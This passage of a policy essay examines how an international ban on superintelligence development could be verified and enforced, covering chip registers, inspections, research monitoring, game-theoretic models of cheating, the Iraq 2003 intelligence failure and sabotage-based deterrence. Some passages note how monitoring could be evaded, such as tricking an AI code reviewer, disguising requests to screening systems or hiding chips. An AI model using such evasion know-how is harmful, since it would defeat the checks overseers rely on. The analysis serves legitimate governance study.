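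Under the draft, companies could keep their chips. The owner of a large data centre would let inspectors in, while the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a monitored site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would update its register of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had confirmed its destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as broken and keep them.

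### Checking a declared site

Inspectors at a declared site mostly have to distinguish running an existing model, which the draft allows, from training a large new one. Chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips running one for customers, so one option is to slow the connections between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could still run a model for customers but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the owner's code.

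Another option is to do something like a financial audit, in which the owner records what its chips have done and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs to check that the results match. Inspectors then work out whether the unverified hours would have been enough for a banned run. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 56 hours. To rule out such a run in a 30-day month of 720 hours, inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of the chips' time, and more if the owner might have spread the run over several months.

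Rerunning jobs requires a computing facility that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard for the United States and China to arrange. Most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. Until then, governments could rely on human inspectors and cameras, if they were willing to let foreigners into their data centres. Under MIRI's draft, chips must be switched off if inspectors cannot verify how they are used, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

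The IAEA also checks the design of nuclear plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing the same for data centres, to make sure nobody builds one with a hidden room for undeclared chips.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would be the most awkward owners to inspect. They have many computers that exceed the cap but have nothing to do with AI, and they would not want foreign inspectors near them. MIRI's draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, though it acknowledges that other members might think this unfair. This would also make checks weakest at the sites where a government would be most likely to put a secret project.

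### Finding undeclared chips

The size of a hidden cluster affects how soon it could complete a banned run and how hard it would be to find. The table gives the time each size needs at the speed assumed above, Scher and colleagues' rough judgement of how hard it would be to find, and their schedule for registering clusters.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding it | Registered by |
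|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 2 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 8 months | Becoming difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 4 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

The deadline falls before a banned run could finish on all but the largest clusters. But the schedule comes from an appendix and conflicts with the main text, which gives countries 120 days to move every cluster above the cap into a declared site. No government has tried to find all the clusters of 100 chips on its territory, so nobody knows whether 100 days would be enough.

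Satellites can reliably identify data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. To find anything smaller, officials would depend on sales records, electricity data and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI to show how much can be learned from public records. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large ones, accounts for 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. If each chip matched an H100, 20,000 of them, a thousandth of the world's stock, could complete a 10²⁴ run in little more than a day. Governments could demand records that Epoch cannot see, but they would have to account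 for almost every chip.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, three companies make nearly all the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. An authority with staff at these companies could record each new chip and check that it reached a declared site. This would not cover chips already sold. MIRI's team thought that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China by 2025.

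Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites, which makes aerial searches less useful. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowers and records of each chip's owners would still help, because neither depends on the size of the site.

Officials who suspect a site need to get inside before anyone can clear it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. MIRI's draft copies this, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in each country. However, every inspection would need the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Each could block inspections of its own territory, even though these two countries most need checking. They would have to rely on spying on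 each other. The draft expects this and partly protects it by forbidding members to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring.

### Monitoring research

Looking for a better training method takes fewer chips than training a frontier model, so even good chip controls would miss some research. Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft, addressed this gap in his June 2026 paper, which considered three kinds of violator. A government with a secret project would have excellent security and perhaps hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would have the most expertise, but the authority would know where it was, and such companies generally obey the law. Academics and other small groups acting from conviction would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

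Scher's 28 methods fall into four groups. Eight are for covert projects, twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves, five check what monitored chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. The table lists leading candidates from each group, with the precedents he gives and weaknesses drawn from his paper and MIRI's draft.

| Aimed at | Method | Precedent | Weakness |
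|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | Rewards for whistleblowers | The SEC pays informants 10–30% of penalties, over $2 billion since 2010 | Governments may see it as paying their citizens to defect |
| Covert projects | Interviews with researchers | Chemical weapons inspectors may question a site's staff | Nobody has a reliable lie detector |
| Covert projects | Search warrants and short-notice inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention | No country has yet used its right to demand one; local officials may warn the target |
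| Declared organisations | Resident auditors | US regulators have kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978 | Harder for companies to accept than requests for records |
| Declared organisations | AI review of research code | Programs that check code for bugs | Someone could trick the reviewing AI or keep code from it |
| Monitored chips | Screening what people ask AI models to do | AI companies already screen for prohibited uses | Users can disguise requests; it misses hidden chips |
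| Spread of models | Protecting the weights of models that can do AI research | Export controls on hacking software, agreed in 2013 | Company security is unlikely to stop a determined state |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find covert projects. The SEC pays whistleblowers from the penalties it collects, but a secret state laboratory would pay no penalty, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards themselves. An informant there might also risk prison or worse, and cash may not be enough without asylum for the informant's family. MIRI's draft would offer that asylum, but nuclear safeguards have no such protection for informants.

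Resident auditors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can compare a reading with a safety limit. An AI auditor would have to judge whether an idea was new and whether it would make general-purpose AI more capable. Automated code review has the same difficulty, though it could protect trade secrets by reporting only the violations it found. Under another of Scher's methods, at least five employees from different divisions would sign a statement that no banned research was under way. This follows the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires American chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. It would cost very little, but a competent cheat would easily defeat it.

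Scher also recommends inspecting the code of permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods. A covert group might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to take full advantage of it, and most large clusters would be monitored. A method in the code that nobody had published before the ban would be evidence of secret research. The check would fail only against a group with a large hidden cluster, and that group would be easier to find by other means.

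### How much computing research needs

The estimate that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of recent training methods comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 methods used in the main phase of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then added up the computing used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The list includes the transformer, the basic design of today's language models. Its inventors used one machine with eight much older chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 could now do in less than a day. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed for training to about a seventh, equal to two years of ordinary progress.

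A group with 16 H100s could therefore make a discovery of that importance without exceeding MIRI's limits on chips or training. Only the ban on research would make its work illegal, and the authority would have no registered cluster to inspect.

But Barnett counted only published experiments, so his figures leave out failed attempts and often the larger tests that followed. Those larger tests matter because many ideas fail at scale. Scher cites research which found that the benefit of several of the most important methods depends on the scale of the training run. A group with eight chips might have one valuable idea among twenty worthless ones and be unable to tell which it was without a larger cluster.

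Barnett also found that the number of operations used for new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity about twofold. If this continued until 2028, a typical new method would take around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, and MIRI's limits would cover much more research than they would have in the past. But some of the growth may only reflect how many chips researchers have, and those with fewer would learn to manage with less computing. Barnett thinks tight limits might even steer them towards methods that need less of it, which would make the authority's job harder. He concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

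### When AI does the research

Many ways of finding a covert project depend on the people in it, who may talk to a friend, change jobs or lose their nerve. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. With 200 members, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). With five members and many AI agents, it is about 5%. Scher expects projects to rely substantially more on AI relative to people within several years.

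Automation also has one advantage for inspectors. Reading everything an AI model writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a scientist's email, and software could do it continuously. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so officials could be confident only if they monitored almost every cluster in the world.

Preventing anyone from building an AI that can do AI research would be simpler. Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the trained model to score poorly on tests of AI research. It may be late for this. MIRI's team wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research by much, but by December 2026 Discovery Loop was already using AI agents to improve its models. For models that already exist, officials could only try to keep the weights from spreading and restrict which models monitored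 chips may run. A list of approved models would be safer than a list of banned ones, because nobody can yet prove that a model cannot do research. The closest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

### How long restraint could last

Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for other countries to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that both pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. In the model, if the country that is behind secretly keeps working, it takes 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. It needs more than six months because most of its earlier progress came from adopting the leader's methods, and there is less left to adopt as the gap closes.

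During the pause, both countries keep adding chips, and in Gan's example their computing capacity doubles every six months. If the trailing country waits a year before cheating, it has four times the capacity and catches up in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months. The leader is as far ahead as before, but it has less than half as long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

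Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country in the example, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if the other side finds out in time, both return to the race. Suppose that monitoring uncovers cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month and that the other side has *w* months to respond. The chance of cheating successfully is then e^(−mw), and cheating does not pay if

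3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556. The response time *w* must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.9 months. The trailing country's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. From then on, the countries would rather race than accept the monitoring they need.

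| Change to the example | Month in which cooperation ends |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries start level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

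Matched safety research makes the pause safer. It lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, so both countries have more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring. With monitoring at half the cost, the figure of 31.8 months comes from the pause's planned length of 36 months, because after 31.8 months a country that cheated could no longer catch up before development was due to restart.

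Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every report of cheating is true and public, and that there are always 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. It treats overtaking the leader's frozen level as a decisive victory, although in Gan's simulation the leader still reaches the final milestone first after the pause ends. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. As long as computing grows during a pause and everything else stays the same, the time to respond keeps shrinking.

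Gan's standard for deterrence is also too weak for an authority that fears extinction. It requires just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, and at that level a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% at the start of the pause would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which would lower each country's payoff by about 6.7, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation.

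Governments could gain time by limiting the supply of chips. MIRI's draft would allow a cap on annual production and would ban research into more efficient AI chips. The result also depends on how dangerous governments think cheating is. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe if one country breaks out alone. If both governments put the chance above 34%, they would value successful cheating less than cooperation, and no monitoring would be needed to deter them. MIRI thinks the danger is at least that great, but its draft includes inspectors in case some governments disagree.

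### The costs of monitoring

**Privacy.** Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure offices where phones are banned. MIRI's draft would have officials follow the careers of people who used to work on banned topics. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and a search warrant for AI code would also let police read everything else on a critic's computer. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, superintelligence might put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who does not would have to accept the certain harms of surveillance, perhaps for decades, to prevent a danger they doubt.

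**Trade secrets.** The technical body that runs MIRI's agreement would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A French or Korean company would therefore be showing its training code to the governments of its strongest competitors. Inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember a short idea, and that may be the most valuable secret. Either government's inspectors could also hold back foreign rivals by refusing to approve their training runs. Automated checks that reported only violations would reduce the leaks, but inspectors could still refuse to approve runs.

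**Open science.** The monitored band begins at 10²² operations, which cost only about $11,000 on rented chips. A university group with a modest grant could need written permission from two foreign governments. Researchers in sensitive fields might also have to register their plans in advance and submit their results before publication, and the draft would forbid anyone to teach, publish or fund prohibited research. American law already treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but few people outside weapons laboratories need that information. Better training methods, by contrast, are useful to hospitals and carmakers as well as to anyone building superintelligence. The draft permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, but someone would have to decide whether a method that improved a medical model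 would also improve a general one.

An authority could reduce these burdens by starting with the least intrusive methods. Whistleblower channels affect few people who are not involved in a violation, and records of large chip orders reveal little about private life. The authority could limit resident auditors and monitoring software to the few companies able to train a frontier model.

Restricting research is among the most objectionable parts of the plan, and MIRI's team says it is normally a bad idea. But without that restriction, the cap on unmonitored chips would eventually fall low enough to cover home computers. MIRI's team doubts that anyone could monitor those and says it would be wrong to try. A government that wanted a lasting ban would therefore have to watch thousands of researchers closely or eventually watch everyone who owned a powerful computer.

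## Acting when the evidence is uncertain

Even after a careful search, officials will often have a suspicion they can neither confirm nor dismiss, based on evidence such as an unexplained electricity bill or the word of one informant, and they still have to decide how to respond. The more a response would hurt an innocent project, and the harder it would be to reverse, the more evidence they should want first.

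### Eight responses, from mild to severe

| Response | Chance of a violation it should require | Can the authority undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | About 1% | Yes; the company loses only staff time |
| Inspection | About 10% | Mostly, but inspectors cannot forget a secret |
| Licence condition | About 30% | Yes |
| Stop order | About 30% for two weeks, over 50% for longer | Partly; staff and customers may leave |
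| Seizure | About 75% | Officials can return chips but not weights they have destroyed |
| Prosecution | About 50% to charge, 90% to convict | A court can quash a conviction but not give back years in prison |
| Sanctions on a state | About 75%, from independent sources | Governments can lift them, but much of the harm remains |
| Sabotage or force | Over 90%, with no slower option left | No |

These percentages are rough suggestions that loosely follow the standards courts use. In a survey of American federal judges that C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982, judges on average put probable cause, which police need for an arrest, at about 45% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90%. Inspections can require much less certainty if companies accept them as a condition of their licence, as nuclear operators do.

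Milder responses also produce evidence that helps officials decide whether to use severe ones. A company that answers a request for information commits itself to an account that inspectors can check, and a licence condition, such as cameras in the chip hall, lets officials keep gathering evidence while the work continues. Officials should skip these steps only if the project might finish before the steps are complete.

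### A decision rule and a worked case

The simplest rule is to act when

p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the project is dangerous, H is the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of acting.

Suppose officials suspect that a startup is building an AI that can break into banks. They put the probability at 15% because that share of their flags was correct when they screened by funding alone. If they are right, a three-month stop order would prevent $500 million of damage. The order would cost the startup $30 million in idle staff and chips either way. The expected benefit is 0.15 × $500 million = $75 million, which exceeds the cost, so the order passes the test. It would pass at any probability above 6% (30 ÷ 500).

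But the rule only compares the stop order with doing nothing. Officials could also inspect the startup first, which might cost $500,000. If the inspection reliably showed whether the project was dangerous, they would stop it only if it was, for an expected gain of $70 million (0.15 × (500 − 30) − 0.5). Stopping it immediately has an expected gain of $45 million (75 − 30). So inspecting first is better unless a dangerous project would have more than about a 35% chance of finishing before the inspection did.

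### When the harm is extinction

American agencies value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess safety regulations. At $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people come to $80 quadrillion ($8 × 10¹⁶). The table gives the lowest probability at which acting is justified under the rule.

| Response and its cost | To prevent $500 million of damage | To prevent extinction |
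|---|---|---|
| Inspection, $500,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 160 billion |
| Three-month stop order, $30 million | 6% | 1 in 2.7 billion |
| Closing a company worth $1 trillion | Never | 1 in 80,000 |

Critics see these results as a flaw in the reasoning. Nobody can tell a probability of 1 in 2.7 billion from one of 1 in 2.7 trillion, so the rule would let officials stop any AI company they chose. It also favors whoever describes the largest disaster. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that warnings about extinction remain vague about how a language model would kill everyone.

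Supporters reply that they intend governments to act on weak evidence, because nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone. They also deny that the probabilities are tiny. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that saving the human race would justify limited military action, or even war if a country that broke the ban chose to escalate.

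The supporters have a good case for reversible steps that impose little burden on a credible project. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a project has a 1% chance of building it, the combined risk is 0.1%, which is far too high to dismiss. Force, however, can also cause a catastrophe. If bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, the expected toll would be 10 million deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the attack would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points to outweigh that toll. Bombing this project would fail that test even if it were certain to stop the work, because it would remove a risk of only 0.1%.

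American leaders have reasoned this way before. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said after the September 11 attacks that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as though it were certain. Cheney's standard goes further than the decision rule, which would still weight the harm by its 1% probability.

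### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They estimated its chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented much of the case to the UN Security Council and described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq six weeks later.

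UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding any such stockpile. On 7 March the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. The chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said he needed months to finish the work.

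After the invasion, the coalition sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to search for the weapons. The group reported in September 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found only a small number of old chemical munitions, but concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild these capabilities once the UN lifted its sanctions. The agencies had therefore been right about his long-term intent but wrong about what he possessed.

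Official inquiries found several causes. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that analysts had built new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies were "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had assumed from the start that Iraq was hiding weapons and, in effect, demanded proof that it wasn't. Their claims about germ weapons relied heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the Americans had not questioned themselves and who later admitted lying. They also thought Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, although experts at the US Department of Energy had said the tubes suited rockets better. The Iraq Survey Group agreed with the experts.

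In Britain, Lord Butler's review (2004) found that ministers had relied on the intelligence more than it warranted. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry (2016) added that they had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified" and had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options.

Iraq's conduct made the error easier to make. It had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and could not properly document what had happened to them. It had also lied to inspectors for years about its germ weapons. Saddam officially denied having any banned weapons, but he did not want Iran, which he had fought for eight years, to be sure that Iraq was defenceless. According to the Iraq Survey Group, some of his generals were surprised to learn shortly before the war that Iraq had none. The agencies were also correcting for an earlier mistake. In 1991, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear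 programme was much more advanced than intelligence had suggested.

### An AI project that exaggerates

Saddam Hussein told inspectors that he had no weapons of mass destruction, but he wanted Iran to think he might. A startup that exaggerates has a similar problem, because it wants investors to believe it has made a secret breakthrough and the authority to believe it hasn't. It may refuse an inspection because inspectors would discover how little it has, and officials could easily take the refusal as a sign of guilt. A government could bluff on a larger scale by hinting at a secret superintelligence to frighten its neighbours.

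Officials need to let a clean inspection change their minds. Suppose that inspectors find nothing at 95% of innocent projects and at 50% of guilty ones, which are good at hiding. If officials start out 70% sure that a project is guilty, one clean inspection should lower that to 55%, and three independent ones should lower it to about 25%. Before the Iraq war, many officials took the failure to find weapons as evidence that Iraq was hiding them well, and anyone who reasons that way will never clear an innocent project.

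An authority could also let founders admit privately that they had exaggerated, then check whether the admission is true. This would work only if founders did not expect the admission to go straight to fraud investigators. But promising secrecy would protect someone who had misled investors. A compromise would be to treat a prompt correction to investors as grounds for a lighter penalty.

AI can make weak evidence look strong. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays a CNN report that, during the war with Iran in spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the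 air, when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake. An authority that used AI to review research code or satellite images would need to keep the original evidence attached to every conclusion, so that a person could check it before anyone acted.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state attacks its rival's AI project before the project succeeds, rather than retaliating afterwards. If each government expects this, neither should think a rush to superintelligence is worth the money.

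A state would escalate its attacks in steps, starting with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and then moving to open cyberattacks on data centres. If those failed, it could bomb the data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

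The most common criticism concerns the red line, the act that would trigger an attack. In a post on X, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs carrying out fully automated AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that this is about as late as anyone could act. Automation also increases gradually, so a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, nobody could say which of Discovery Loop's 5,000 automated research cycles, if any, should have alarmed a foreign government.

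In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a laboratory could cross the line on AI research without anyone outside knowing.

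Poor visibility is therefore the more serious problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and American officials mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and sabotage the project. Officials could also miss a new training method that needs few chips, given that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. If each side fears that the other is about to attack, both have a reason to attack first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. But Karl Mueller points out that a government might attack because it wrongly believed that AGI would do so.

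Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their plan, and that the plan at least encourages governments to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to use the threat to obtain the inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security must be "strong enough to prevent proliferation to non-state actors" but weak enough for rival countries to see in and do damage. Better protection against thieves, which Hendrycks and colleagues also want, would weaken their form of deterrence.

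Sabotage may also only delay a project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, add that a state loses roughly as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival wreck it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These benefits are real but fall well short of preventing superintelligence.

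If covert methods fail, the remaining options are much more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over a race, but warns that deterrence would become unstable if projects grew so resistant to hacking that only missiles could stop them. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report in which Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He lists bombing as the last and riskiest option.

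*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why fear of disaster restrained nuclear powers but might not restrain competitors in AI. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π,

where I is the upfront cost, π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, and D is the damage if it does not. With I = 1, π = 0.1 and D = 100, the prize would have to exceed 910. If the war would be ten times as destructive, the prize would have to exceed 9,010. A worse war therefore makes waiting more attractive. In the AGI race, a country that waits does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because its rival continues, and it also expects to be dominated by the winner. Hendrycks and Khoja reject comparisons of this kind because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. That is a fair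 answer only if states can reliably find and wreck a project in time, which brings the argument back to visibility.

Other researchers would rather give governments less reason to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to discourage an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience would make a mistaken attack less likely, but it would also protect a dangerous project.

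### Protective actions in MIRI's draft

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted also allows force, but sets limits on it. When a member suspects another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The executive council can then order more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

If there is "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, the draft allows any member to take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the attacker may not use them to take territory or change a government. The attacker must publicly state its purpose, targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members agree not to retaliate, and the council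 reviews each action afterwards. A country that leaves the agreement can still be a target.

The draft sets no standard for how strong evidence must be to count as credible, and the American case against Iraq would probably have seemed strong enough to many governments in early 2003. The attacker has to state its purpose but does not have to publish its evidence. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and if the United States or China were the attacker, it would help judge its own conduct. A country outside the agreement also hasn't promised not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that states would act in self-defence whatever a treaty said, so it is safer to write down the limits. They could improve the draft by requiring the attacker to give its evidence to the other members before any attack that could wait a few days.

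MIRI's team cites the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes also show a drawback of using force, because the IAEA then lost track of the uranium at the bombed sites. An attack on data centres might similarly destroy chips that inspectors could see, while copies of the model weights survived out of their view.

### Acting alone or in a coalition

In 2025, MIRI estimated that an American pause would gain about six months. That still seems reasonable in December 2026, since the best Chinese models remain some months behind the best American ones. But a lead can take longer to close than its size suggests, and in Gan's model a rival needs twelve months to close a six-month gap. A pause could also gain less than six months if American researchers moved abroad or a thief sold the leading weights. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from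 today's frontier to superintelligence.

Under the decision rule, an authority acting alone therefore cannot count the whole of humanity as the harm it prevents. Suppose six months of extra safety research would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.5%. That would still save 40 million lives on average (0.5% of 8 billion), so a short pause could be well justified. But if the pause let a less careful developer take the lead, the risk might rise instead. When the stakes are this high, it is more important for officials to be sure that they are reducing the risk than to know its exact size.

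A coalition reduces this problem by leaving fewer places for the work to go. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or by threatening sanctions. According to the book's website, any leader who understood the danger would want to join, and one who did not would still hesitate to defy the great powers. Governments have not yet accepted the premise. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported on 14 September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. Eight days later, Trump rejected global control of AI in his UN speech.

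A smaller agreement might be easier to reach. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers one that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check them, without capping what either could build. Each would get a warning of what the other was doing. Daley recommends deciding beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. He also warns that a country confident of winning permanent dominance would have no reason to join.

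How much doubt to accept is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a judgement about how much uncertainty that government could tolerate, and Daley points out that no seismologist had calculated either one. The treaty the two governments signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

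A coalition can also make its members too confident. Several governments believed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, but much of that belief came from one informant, known as Curveball. Before treating an ally's agreement as confirmation, officials should find out whether the ally has its own source.

### Safeguards against abuse

A government that can stop AI projects could use that power against a company that criticised it, and a company could report a rival on thin evidence. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* answers that governments already ban dangerous technologies, and that one more ban would add little to their power. This is true of the ban itself, but the authority to close a company on a 30% suspicion would add more. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did not even describe the danger.

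An independent judge should therefore approve any stop order, either beforehand or very soon afterwards. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is a useful model. It requires both a minister and a judicial commissioner to approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants. In an emergency the minister can act first, but the commissioner must decide within three working days. A stop order on an AI project could expire after three working days unless a judge renewed it, and officials would need stronger evidence at each renewal.

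Much of the evidence would be secret, which would make it hard for a company to appeal. The American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents long heard only the government's side, and it rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Officials often changed applications after the court's staff objected, so the low rejection rate exaggerates how compliant the court was. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side. An AI court would need such lawyers in every contested case, along with technical experts independent of the authority and the company's competitors.

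Compensation would make mistakes less damaging and might make companies more willing to cooperate. During Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, the government slaughtered millions of farm animals, including healthy animals on farms next to infected farms, and paid farmers more than £1 billion. It did not need to prove that each animal was infected, because it paid for those it destroyed as a precaution.

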